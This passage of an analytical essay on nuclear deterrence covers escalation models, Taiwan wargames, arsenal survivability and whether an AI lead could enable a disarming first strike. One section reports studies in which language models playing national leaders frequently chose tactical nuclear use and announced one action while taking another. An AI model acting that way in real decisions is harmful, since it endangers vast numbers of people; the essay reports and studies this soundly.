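Schram then works backwards to find when war happens. Let v be the value of the asset, c the cost of conventional fighting per unit of time and N the loss from a nuclear exchange. (Schram lets these differ between the two states, but the example below keeps them equal.) The defender is willing to fight only if its chance of winning is at least

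1 − αv/(c + nN),

and the challenger stays away only if the defender's chance is at least

αv/(c + nN).

Deterrence requires the defender to be strong enough both to be willing to fight and to keep the challenger away. If the defender meets only the first condition, there is a war.

Suppose α = 1, c = 5 and the asset is worth 4. Without nuclear weapons, the defender will fight if p is at least 0.2 but needs p = 0.8 to deter a challenge. Adding a small nuclear risk, with n = 0.01 and N = 100, moves these thresholds to 0.33 and 0.67. War then occurs over a narrower range of force levels, and the defender can deter with weaker forces because the challenger has more to fear.

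If the asset is worth only 2, the challenger is easy to deter, and the problem is whether the defender is willing to fight. Nuclear risk raises the p the defender needs before it will fight from 0.6 to 0.67, so it has to build more conventional forces to keep its threat believable.

Schram's main result is that nuclear risk partly replaces conventional forces when both sides care a great deal about the disputed asset, but can increase the need for them when both care less. He argues that this helps explain why the United States found it hard to rely on nuclear weapons in place of conventional forces outside Europe.

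In the same model, states can fight limited wars with heavy losses despite the risk of escalation. If the defender of the asset worth 4 can't raise its chance of winning above 0.6, it can't deter the challenger, because deterrence requires a chance of 0.67. If they fight, the chance of a nuclear exchange is only 0.24 percent, which makes each side's average loss from one 0.24. Each side also loses about 1.2 from conventional fighting, almost a third of the asset's value. War is still worth 0.96 to the defender (before the cost of its forces) and 0.16 to the challenger, while backing down is worth nothing to either. Both therefore choose to fight, even though the loss from a nuclear exchange would be 25 times the asset's value.

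Nuclear risk also changes how states prepare to fight. Earlier work, including Powell's, suggested that states would use less force. Schram finds that they try to shorten the war, which can mean sending overwhelming force. He interprets the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 partly this way.

The link between strength and risk depends on the assumption that one-sided wars end quickly. Schram cites a good deal of evidence for this assumption and one study against it. He leaves open the possibility that a very large opening attack would itself raise the risk of escalation. His model also excludes deliberate nuclear use, so it does not cover a losing government that uses nuclear weapons as a gamble to save itself.

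### Why a larger lead can make attack less attractive

If Schram's formula captured all of the escalation risk, a larger lead would help an attacker in two ways, by raising its chance of victory and by shortening the war. But a larger lead also brings the rival closer to total defeat, which makes deliberate escalation more likely. The table compares the two effects, using the earlier values (G = 1, L = 1, I = 0.1, D = 20 and k = 2). The war-length columns use Schram's formula with α = 1 and n = 0.2. The fear-of-defeat columns assume that q is half a percentage point multiplied by r.

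| Technological gap r | Chance of victory | q if war length drives it | Value of attacking | q if fear of defeat drives it | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.8% | −1.05 | 0.5% | −0.20 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.1% | −0.12 | 1.0% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.8% | 0.35 | 1.5% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.7% | 0.68 | 2.5% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.2% | 0.84 | 5.0% | −0.12 |

If the risk of nuclear escalation depends on how long the war lasts, attacking becomes more attractive as the lead grows. If the risk depends on fear of defeat, attacking is most attractive at a lead of about 3 and stops being worthwhile at about 9, so a lead can be too large as well as too small to justify an attack.

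This is because each extra percentage point of p is worth 0.02 to the attacker, while each extra point of q takes away 0.2. A larger lead therefore makes attack less attractive whenever it raises q by more than a tenth of a point for each point it adds to p. This can easily happen when the lead is already large. Going from r = 5 to r = 10 adds less than 3 points to the chance of victory, so a 0.3-point increase in q would cancel the benefit.

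A real war would probably involve both effects. If the leading state could seize a small territory within days and then stop, the war-length columns might be a better guide. If it wanted to overthrow the rival government, winning quickly would only make that government desperate sooner.

### Whether a losing state would carry out its threat

A serious objection to the fear-of-defeat columns is that once a state has lost the conventional war, nuclear retaliation will not undo the defeat and may get the state destroyed. Schram says that no state would intentionally launch a strategic nuclear strike on a rival able to retaliate unless its own existence was at stake. A leading state with limited aims might therefore conclude that its rival's nuclear threats were empty.

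Even so, the leading state would have to be very sure that a defeated rival would hold back. A 95 percent chance of being right would still leave q at 5 percent, which is above the ceiling in the example. The rival also has options short of a suicidal attack. It can use a few nuclear weapons on military targets and leave the leading state to decide whether to continue, or it can create risks of the kind Schelling described.

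Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, criticise deterrence theory on different grounds. The classical theory holds that war becomes less likely as the total damage it would cause rises, and that mutual assured destruction makes peace secure. In one well-known version of the theory, the United States and the Soviet Union reached mutual assured destruction only around 1974. Before then, the weaker side could not always deter the stronger, and China was in the same position against the Soviet Union. Yet no nuclear war followed. Kugler and Zagare accept that American restraint might explain the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, but they think the classical theory can only attribute the peace between the Soviet Union and China to luck.

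They assume instead that leaders decide on war much as they did before 1945, by asking what they would gain or lose compared with their present position. On this view, deterrence can fail even if nuclear war would be ruinous, and the most dangerous time is when a dissatisfied challenger has caught up with the leading state or just overtaken it. When one state is far ahead, they expect the weaker one to give way without a fight.

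Their evidence comes mostly from conventional wars over about 150 years, and even there, only about half of the cases in which one major power overtook another led to a major war. Their assumption also leaves qD in the attacker's calculation, because nuclear damage would be a very large loss compared with the attacker's present position. They give good reason to doubt that a high D guarantees peace, but much less reason to think that leaders would ignore D.

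### The stability–instability paradox

If neither side believes the other will use nuclear weapons, both have less to fear from a conventional war, so a stable nuclear balance may make smaller wars more likely. This is called the *stability–instability paradox*. Powell's model includes a version of it, in which states use less force when the nuclear balance is less stable, meaning that additional force raises the risk more sharply. Schram also finds that more nuclear instability means fewer wars, although his states sometimes respond to it with more force when they do fight.

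Safer nuclear forces can therefore make attack more attractive to a leading state. Suppose the lagging state improves its command systems and q falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. In the example with k = 2, no lead could have justified an attack before the change, but a lead of 1.7 is enough afterwards.

The overall chance of nuclear war depends on the chance of a conventional war as well as on q, so it can rise even if q falls. For example, if the chance of a conventional war in some period rose from 2 percent to 10 percent while q fell from 5 percent to 2 percent, the chance of nuclear war would double from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent.

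### Evidence from wargames

Nuclear-armed great powers have never fought a large conventional war with each other, so nobody can measure q directly. Wargames are one substitute. *Confronting Armageddon* (Mark Cancian and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, developed the game with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many of the 85 players had senior experience in military operations, nuclear strategy or the region. They acted as operational commanders who could recommend nuclear use or a negotiated settlement.

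In 12 of the 15 games, the invasion force on Taiwan came close to defeat. Seven of those 12 China teams turned to nuclear weapons, typically using between 12 and 30. In the only other case of this kind, a US team used them because it wrongly believed it was losing. (Two China teams also opened their games with a high-altitude nuclear burst that produced an electromagnetic pulse, and the conventional fighting continued afterwards.)

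The results strongly support the idea that losing states are the most likely to escalate, but they give much less support to Posen's mechanism. Cancian and colleagues found that neither conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland nor attacks on nuclear systems drove decisions to use nuclear weapons. The teams thought mainly about what defeat would mean and whether they had an acceptable way out. Many China teams feared that losing the war could end Communist Party rule.

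American nuclear superiority made no difference either. Matthew Cancian's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that the China teams understood that the United States could do catastrophic damage, but did not care whether it would use 300 warheads or 1,000. They expected the United States to hold back from a strategic attack as long as it couldn't destroy all of China's nuclear forces. A leading state should therefore not assume that having many more warheads than its rival will keep q low.

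What happened after the seven Chinese decisions varied a great deal:

- In three games, the US team struck targets in or around Chinese cities and the war became a global nuclear exchange.
- In two, the US team withdrew and China kept part of Taiwan.
- In one, the US team attacked China's nuclear forces, and China again kept part of Taiwan.
- In one, the US team used nuclear weapons against Chinese operational targets on Taiwan, and the two sides returned to the situation before the war.

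D is therefore better understood as an average over outcomes that range from the loss of some military forces to the loss of most large cities.

The designers warn against reading seven out of 12 as a 58 percent chance that a losing state escalates. They played down politics to study military reasons for nuclear use, and Matthew Cancian notes that real leaders might hold back out of fear or moral objections. The rules also affected the results, because the combat models tended to give China early success followed by heavy losses. The players also faced no real risk of losing a city. But even a tenth of the rate in the games would exceed the ceiling in the worked example.

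The games also differ from a war in which a leading state attacks its rival. China started the war in every game, over territory it didn't control. A state defending its own territory and government might have more reason to escalate.

Other exercises only partly support this picture. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) ran two, and neither China team felt a need to use nuclear weapons early, though both made nuclear threats at the start. In one exercise, the China team later used a low-yield weapon against Guam in response to attacks on the Chinese mainland, a kind of response that CSIS did not find. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (2026) concludes that the two sides could keep a nuclear war over Taiwan from becoming a large strategic exchange. But the designers scripted nuclear escalation three weeks into the war, so the exercise can't show how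 likely escalation is.

### Evidence from expert forecasts

Forecasts draw on people's judgement of real governments, but they usually don't estimate how likely a conventional war between nuclear states is to turn nuclear. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) surveyed nearly 350 strategists and forecasters in late 2024 about the following ten years. Respondents raised scenarios including another world war and the use of nuclear weapons.

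A forecast of nuclear use within ten years combines the chance of a war with the chance that it escalates, and may also include nuclear use outside a great-power war. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a conventional war between great powers occurs and turns nuclear at 1 percent. That could mean a 10 percent chance of war and a q of 10 percent, or a 50 percent chance of war and a q of 2 percent. A leading state would find attack much more attractive in the second case. To estimate q, a survey would have to ask how likely a particular war would be to turn nuclear if it had already begun. Even then, the experts would have no past cases to check their answers against.

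### Evidence from language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had large language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another. There was also a small chance that an accident would make an action more extreme than the one chosen, and the other side couldn't tell that it was an accident.

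At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Payne could observe the opponent's response to 268 nuclear-level actions, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of them. The figure fell to 18 percent for tactical nuclear use or anything more extreme. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases an accident had turned a lesser nuclear action into a full attack.

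The 25 percent figure measures how often an opponent backed away after a nuclear action, including alerts and threats as well as attacks, so it is not an estimate of q. It is more relevant to whether a state can end a war by escalating. In these games it usually couldn't, which would lower the odds for a losing government that was gambling for resurrection.

The rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, so a side that backed down could lose territory immediately. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This resembles the behaviour of the losing China teams, since a deadline can make defeat certain unless something changes. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate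 the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

Models showed much more restraint in a different test. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a response in 76 crisis scenarios, with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent. For three of the eight, the share of nuclear answers rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when the researchers told them that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option.

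GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and the results differ partly because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28 percent of games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, so the rules, the scenarios and the opponents' behaviour probably account for much of the remaining difference.

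Neither study can show what a government would do. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and the models answered the same escalation question the same way in all five runs only 43 percent of the time. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also thinks it possible that human restraint looks strong only because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it.

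## Whether a technological lead can prevent nuclear retaliation

In the analysis so far, the leading state attacks only if the gain is large enough to outweigh the risk of nuclear retaliation. One kind of technological lead could remove that risk by letting the leading state destroy the lagging state's nuclear weapons before launch, block the launch orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight. If it could rely on these methods, a lead of about 10 percent would be enough to justify attack in the worked example with k = 2.

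Strategists call an attack that destroys every enemy weapon a *splendid first strike*. In the earlier example, such a strike was worth trying only with at least a 95.7 percent chance of complete success. That is hard to reach because the attacker has to succeed against every weapon at once.

### Why destroying almost every launcher is not enough

Suppose the lagging state has m missile launchers and the leading state has a chance h of destroying each one. If the result against one launcher tells us nothing about the result against the others, the chance that no launcher survives is

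π = h^m.

If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, π, the chance of destroying all of them, is only about 13 percent. On average, two launchers survive. To raise π to 95.7 percent, the attacker needs a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each launcher, or about one failure in 4,500 attempts.

| Number of launchers | Chance that none survives if h = 99% | Chance that none survives if h = 99.9% | h needed for a 95.7% chance |
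|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.96% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99.996% |

Each time the lagging state doubles its launchers, it halves the failure rate per launcher that the attacker can tolerate. Submarines pose a similar problem in far smaller numbers, because one submarine can carry many warheads. If the lagging state had only four submarines at sea and no other weapons, the attacker would still need a 98.9 percent chance of sinking each one.

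The formula assumes that failures are independent. This is reasonable for mechanical faults, which an attacker can deal with by aiming several weapons at each target. If each weapon has a 90 percent chance of destroying a launcher, two give 99 percent and four give 99.99 percent, which would raise π against 200 launchers to 98 percent. But extra weapons don't help if the attacker has the wrong location, because all four will miss.

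Many failures would also have a common cause, such as a fault in the tracking system. Suppose this system has a 99 percent chance of working, which lets the attacker destroy every launcher, and a 1 percent chance of failing, which leaves every launcher intact. Each launcher still has a 99 percent chance of destruction, but π is now 99 percent instead of 13 percent. Correlation can therefore favour the attacker, although a failed strike now leaves all 200 launchers intact, not just two or three. A common fault also limits π, however many weapons the attacker uses. If there is a 5 percent chance that decoys have fooled the whole tracking system, π can't exceed 95 percent, which is too low in the example.

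### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos don't move, so an attacker can usually learn where they are. The lagging state's ability to retaliate therefore depends mainly on submarines and on missiles carried by truck. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy explain that submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Low-frequency sound travels far through water, but the ocean is noisy and modern submarines are very quiet. Some have collided underwater because neither crew detected the other.

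AI could help an attacker find submarines by combining many weak signals, such as faint sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and slight wakes on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes large constellations of satellites that would use radar to look for wakes and lasers to look for the submarines themselves. The lasers could reach a depth of about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. The satellites would locate submarines only occasionally, so Pimpale expects an attacker to need underwater drones to follow them continuously.

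The defender can respond at each step. It can jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines near its own coast, where its sensors and ships can protect them. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, repeats a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy ships. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

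Submarines have been vulnerable before, though. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but that American tracking was never good enough for a splendid first strike.

Mobile launchers move over a smaller area than submarines do, on roads that satellites can photograph. AI could search satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts, which would reduce the area an attacker had to bombard. The defender's countermeasures are often simple: nets over roads, movement at night or under cloud, faster trucks and decoys. In wartime, the defender could also destroy some of the satellites.

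Decoys use up the attacker's weapons. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 warheads, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. Against 200 launchers it can aim five at each, and π is 99.8 percent. If the defender adds 800 decoys that the attacker can't tell from the real launchers, the attacker can aim only one warhead at each target, and π falls to almost zero. The decoys need to be convincing, but the defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to build them.

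This matters only if the launchers have left their bases. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, cite reports that in peacetime China kept its mobile missiles in garrison and stored their warheads elsewhere. In a crisis, it would have to move the warheads by road or rail and fit them to the missiles, and American intelligence might detect this. A lagging state with excellent mobile missiles could therefore lose most of them to a surprise attack, even if its rival had no new way of finding launchers in the field. It could reduce this danger by keeping some armed missiles on patrol at all times, but that would increase the risk of accidents.

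### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defences doesn't have to destroy everything on the ground. In the earlier example, the strike had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers. If each launcher holds one missile with one warhead, and defences stop 90 percent of the missiles that survive, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 13 percent to 82 percent. If defences stop 97.8 percent, the chance is 95.7 percent.

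Present defences are far from being able to reliably stop every warhead that survives a first strike. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If ten warheads survived and the defender fired four interceptors at each, the chance of stopping them all would be about 66 percent. If each warhead travelled with one convincing decoy, the defender could fire only two interceptors at each object, and the chance would fall to about 10 percent. With 20 real warheads and no decoys, the chance would be 1 percent.

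More interceptors would help, but they are expensive. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors so cheap that a superpower could put about 100,000 of them in orbit.

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner also expects large improvements, and cites as encouraging an Iranian attack on Israel in which Israel and its partners intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. But at that rate three missiles still get through, and they could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear rather than conventional warheads. Defending a whole continent against long-range missiles is also much harder than defending a small country against weaker ones.

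The lagging state can make interception harder with missiles that manoeuvre in flight, or with weapons that travel partway round the Earth in orbit and come down from an unexpected direction. It can also avoid missiles altogether. Fearon points to Poseidon, a very long-range Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, and says that American missile defences seem to have encouraged Russia to develop it. He adds that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance. A perfect shield against missiles would increase the incentive to do so.

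### Disrupting command systems

The leading state might try to stop anyone from ordering the use of a rival's nuclear weapons, rather than attack the weapons themselves. A nuclear command system has to detect an attack, reach the leaders and pass their orders to the forces. The American one contains more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and command posts on the ground and in the air. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a system, and also the hardest to assess, because governments keep the weaknesses and defences secret.

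A successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation. The missiles would still exist, and their owner could repair the network or find another way to send the launch order. The attacker would therefore need to destroy the weapons during the delay, or overthrow the government, and would again need near-perfect success.

Fearon recommends strict "air-gapping", or physically separating control systems from outside networks, and suggests printed tables of random codes to protect the radio links that must remain. States can also arrange to retaliate without orders from a surviving leader. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the United Kingdom appears to have been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack had killed its leaders.

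A state may also plan to launch its missiles when it detects an attack, before any warheads land. This policy, called launch on warning, would defeat a strike on silos, but it leaves leaders very little time to check whether the warning is real. Missiles from a submarine near the coast can arrive in about ten minutes. Pimpale thinks an attacker's missiles could arrive before leaders decide, and that AI-assisted hacking could make leaders trust their sensors less. Launch on warning and automatic retaliation both make a disarming strike less attractive, but they also increase the chance of nuclear war by mistake.

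### Published estimates of survivability

*The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press 2006) gives the best-known estimate for Russia. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction.) Lieber and Press used a simple model of a nuclear exchange and concluded that the United States was close to being able to disarm the long-range forces of both Russia and China. Their result assumed a surprise attack on forces at their peacetime level of alert, and they expected a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal to fail. But a government is most likely to consider such an attack during a crisis, when the other side has probably already raised its alert level.

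*Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), published on a website about Russian nuclear forces, also disputes several of their statements about Russian bombers, including one about how often crews train. It points out that the bombers hardly affect the estimate, because neither Soviet nor Russian planners would have assumed that any would survive a surprise attack.

Glaser and Fetter calculate that an American first strike on China's force of about 20 silo-based missiles would have had a 55 to 95 percent chance of destroying them all, and at least a 90 percent chance of leaving no more than one. They assume that the United States has identified all the silos, which they consider very likely. If it could also detect its own failed missiles and quickly send replacements, the chance of destroying all the Chinese missiles would be at least 90 percent.

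If the failures were independent, the first range would imply a 97 to 99.7 percent chance of destroying each silo. Against 100 silos, the same chance per silo would give only a 5 to 77 percent chance of destroying all of them. A lagging state can therefore gain a lot of protection by building more silos, even if each one is still as vulnerable.

Glaser and Fetter, by contrast, think China could win a competition between its mobile missile launchers and American efforts to find them, provided that it armed enough launchers, spread them over a large area and avoided detection. They warn that the outcome depends in the medium term on how China operates its forces, and in the longer term on whether the United States deploys systems that can reliably find and destroy moving targets.

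Chinese scholars have been less certain that China could retaliate. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) models a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and finds that Chinese retaliation was far from assured. According to a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), Li Bin and Nie Hongyi argue that missiles from American submarines close to China would leave its mobile launchers less time to move, and that even a limited missile defence could create doubt about retaliation if a massive first strike had already destroyed most of the Chinese force. But they think China can protect its deterrent with cheap countermeasures.

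These estimates describe a much smaller arsenal than China now has. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China to grow its arsenal from about 350 deliverable warheads to about 700 within a few years, and cited a US Department of Defense projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Prawdzik (2023), in *Wargame Report*, summarises the CNAS wargames on Taiwan, which found that a larger and more varied arsenal made China's ability to retaliate more likely to survive.

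Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accurate missiles have made hardened silos less protective, and that better sensors have made weapons harder to hide. Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to consider one.

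### How many surviving warheads are enough to deter

The estimates use different definitions of success. In the formula for π, the strike fails if even one launcher survives. With 200 launchers and a 99 percent chance of destroying each, at least one survives 87 percent of the time, but the chance that ten or more survive is less than one in 10,000. An attacker willing to absorb nine nuclear explosions would therefore regard the same strike as almost certain to succeed.

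In the 1960s, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara defined "assured destruction" of the Soviet Union as killing 20 to 25 percent of its population and destroying half of its industry. American officials, counting mainly the effects of blast, calculated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. Later analysts who included fire calculated that 70 such warheads would kill 20 percent of the Soviet population and 40 would kill 20 percent of the American population.

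Glaser and Fetter use those 40 megatons as the upper end of a range to judge whether a first strike would benefit the United States in an all-out nuclear war. The lower end is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of national output, and the collapse of power, transport and communications could spread the harm much further.

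They stress that this range does not measure what would deter an attack. Losing ten cities is much better than losing a hundred if a nuclear war is about to happen anyway, but a government deciding whether to start a war compares losing ten with losing none. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as "a catastrophic blunder". Glaser and Fetter agree that American leaders would take very few actions, if any, that they expected to lead to the loss of an American city.

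The attack inequality shows how strong this position is. Suppose the strike leaves two launchers on average and each survivor destroys one city. If victory is worth 1, the operation itself subtracts 0.1, and the attacker wins regardless, then attacking is worthwhile only if losing a city is valued at less than 0.45. The leading state would have to value victory more than twice as much as one of its own cities. If it values a city at 5, it expects to lose cities worth 10 for a victory worth 1.

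Under the same valuation, one surviving warhead would make D roughly 5, and the strike would need about an 85 percent chance of complete success. If ten warheads survived, D would be about 50 and the strike would need about a 98.2 percent chance. The D of 20 in the worked example represents about four lost cities. D probably grows more slowly than the number of warheads, because the first few would hit the largest cities. A lagging state would therefore get much of its protection from the first few warheads that survive.

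Some American officials have thought that a state could lose its deterrent even if it could still kill millions of people. Glaser and Fetter quote a document from the Johnson years in which the secretary of defence wrote that the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent" if the United States could cut its own deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter doubt this, because they find it hard to think of anything an American president would do at the risk of 10 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million.

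A small nuclear force may fail to deter an enemy that thinks it can destroy the whole arsenal. Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, writes that China relies on "first strike uncertainty", leaving its rivals unsure whether a disarming strike would fully succeed. He argues that this uncertainty has to be large enough to deter, since the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear attack in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons. According to Wu, the two superpowers did not begin to believe that China could retaliate until it deployed the DF-3 missile in the mid-1970s, and Chinese leaders themselves were not confident of this until the mid-1980s.

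No attack followed in 1969, and China remained at peace with both superpowers for decades while its retaliation was uncertain. Wu concludes in his later article that China needs very little to feel that it can deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes a similar "optimistic" view that even a vulnerable arsenal can have a large deterrent effect. However, the peace is weak evidence for this view because the superpowers may have had little to gain from attacking.

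A partial ability to disarm a rival is more dangerous in a crisis. A leader who expects the rival to launch all 200 of its missiles may prefer to strike first and leave it with only two, even though the same strike would have made no sense a week earlier.

### The argument that an AI lead could end nuclear deterrence

*Situational Awareness* makes the boldest case that a technological lead can prevent nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition, with what he estimates was a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be just as decisive, and thinks a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very rapidly. The leading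 state could then use better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage nuclear forces with tiny drones, and build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can win a conventional war, but not that it can make a disarming strike succeed, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Losing one tank for every hundred destroyed is an overwhelming victory, but a disarming strike that missed one launcher in a hundred would probably bring retaliation. Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends on the new technologies that superintelligence might invent, and he acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress.

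Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a disarming strike has been infeasible mainly because the satellites, drones and interceptors would cost too much. He argues that by the mid-2030s, even without superintelligence, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The outcome depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million, the side building missiles wins the competition when an interceptor costs $10 million, but loses it when an interceptor costs $100,000.

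That example depends on a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the lagging state could still add cheap decoys. Pimpale also assumes that the lagging state's costs stay the same, but a state a year or two behind could probably use its own AI to make missiles and decoys more cheaply.

The accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, give some idea of how far costs could fall. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. A tenfold reduction is possible on these figures, but the rest of it would have to come from building and launching the rockets. Pimpale expects some savings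 there too, because this spending includes engineers' pay and the price of specialised parts. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

Fearon argues the opposite in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution". To end deterrence, he writes, AI would have to provide either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and the lagging state could frustrate both in so many ways that it would not need AI as good as the leader's. He draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from huge numbers of sensors may be too hard for any computer if the defender uses enough decoys and deception. But results about computational difficulty usually concern the hardest cases, and a careless defender might leave the attacker an easier problem.

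Fearon accepts that nuclear deterrence would fail if AI could control the minds of enemy leaders. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the lagging state left its forces as they were. He expects that state to respond, though the resulting arms race could be dangerous. The two sides therefore agree that a lead could threaten an arsenal that never changes. They disagree about how fast each state could deploy new systems, what the lagging state would notice in time, and whether the attacker could ever trust a plan it had not tested.

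### How fast each side could deploy new systems

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to build the forces for a disarming strike. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. The leading state would therefore need a much wider lead, or need to keep its advantage while it built satellites and interceptors. He thinks it could keep its advantage because better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next.

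Fearon expects slower progress, because people must build factories, train crews and settle thousands of practical questions before a brilliant design becomes a weapon. But the defender would face delays too. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that even modest changes to American warheads usually take about ten years. The first Columbia-class missile submarine entered construction in 2020 and should be ready in 2031.

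Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia submarines made its first patrol, detection science would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected for the end of that submarine's life. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and the paper says estimates of how much AI will speed up military science are still very uncertain.

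If this happened, a lagging state couldn't replace its submarines quickly enough, but it could use nets, decoys and more frequent patrols, which take much less time, to protect its missiles while it developed something better. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to deliver nuclear weapons so that one breakthrough can't defeat them all, though they admit this could start a destabilising arms race. Lalwani accepts that a very sudden jump in AI could change her conclusions, because her argument depends on the defender having time to respond.

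### What the lagging state would notice

A state can't easily hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Its rival would see the launches and have years to prepare. Better software is easier to hide. If an AI system found a new way to detect submarines in data from existing sensors, the lagging state might see no change and so have no reason to move its submarines or build decoys. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will make major scientific discoveries inside a data centre with very little for outsiders to observe.

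Pimpale compares a secret build-up with a public one. Secrecy prevents countermeasures, but spies could expose the plan at any time, and the leading state would gain nothing from a secret build-up unless it launched a nuclear attack. A public build-up might persuade the lagging state to give in without a fight, but that state would also learn what it had to defeat.

This makes a complete and secret disarming capability unlikely unless the leading state can do without large visible systems. Missile defences would make up for a few missed launchers, but they are the hardest part to conceal. Without them, the attacker again needs a 99.98 percent chance of success against each of 200 launchers.

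The attacker also may not know whether its list of launchers is complete, even if it knows where every launcher on the list is. A few warheads in an unknown tunnel would be enough to defeat the strike, and better tracking of known launchers would not reveal them.

### Whether an attacker could trust an untested plan

The leading state could test many parts of a disarming strike, for example by practising tracking on its own submarines and firing interceptors at its own missiles, but it could not test everything together against the real enemy. Winter-Levy adds that it could not test its cyberweapons on the enemy's command network, because the enemy might mistake the test for the start of an attack. It would have to build a copy of the network from what its spies had learned.

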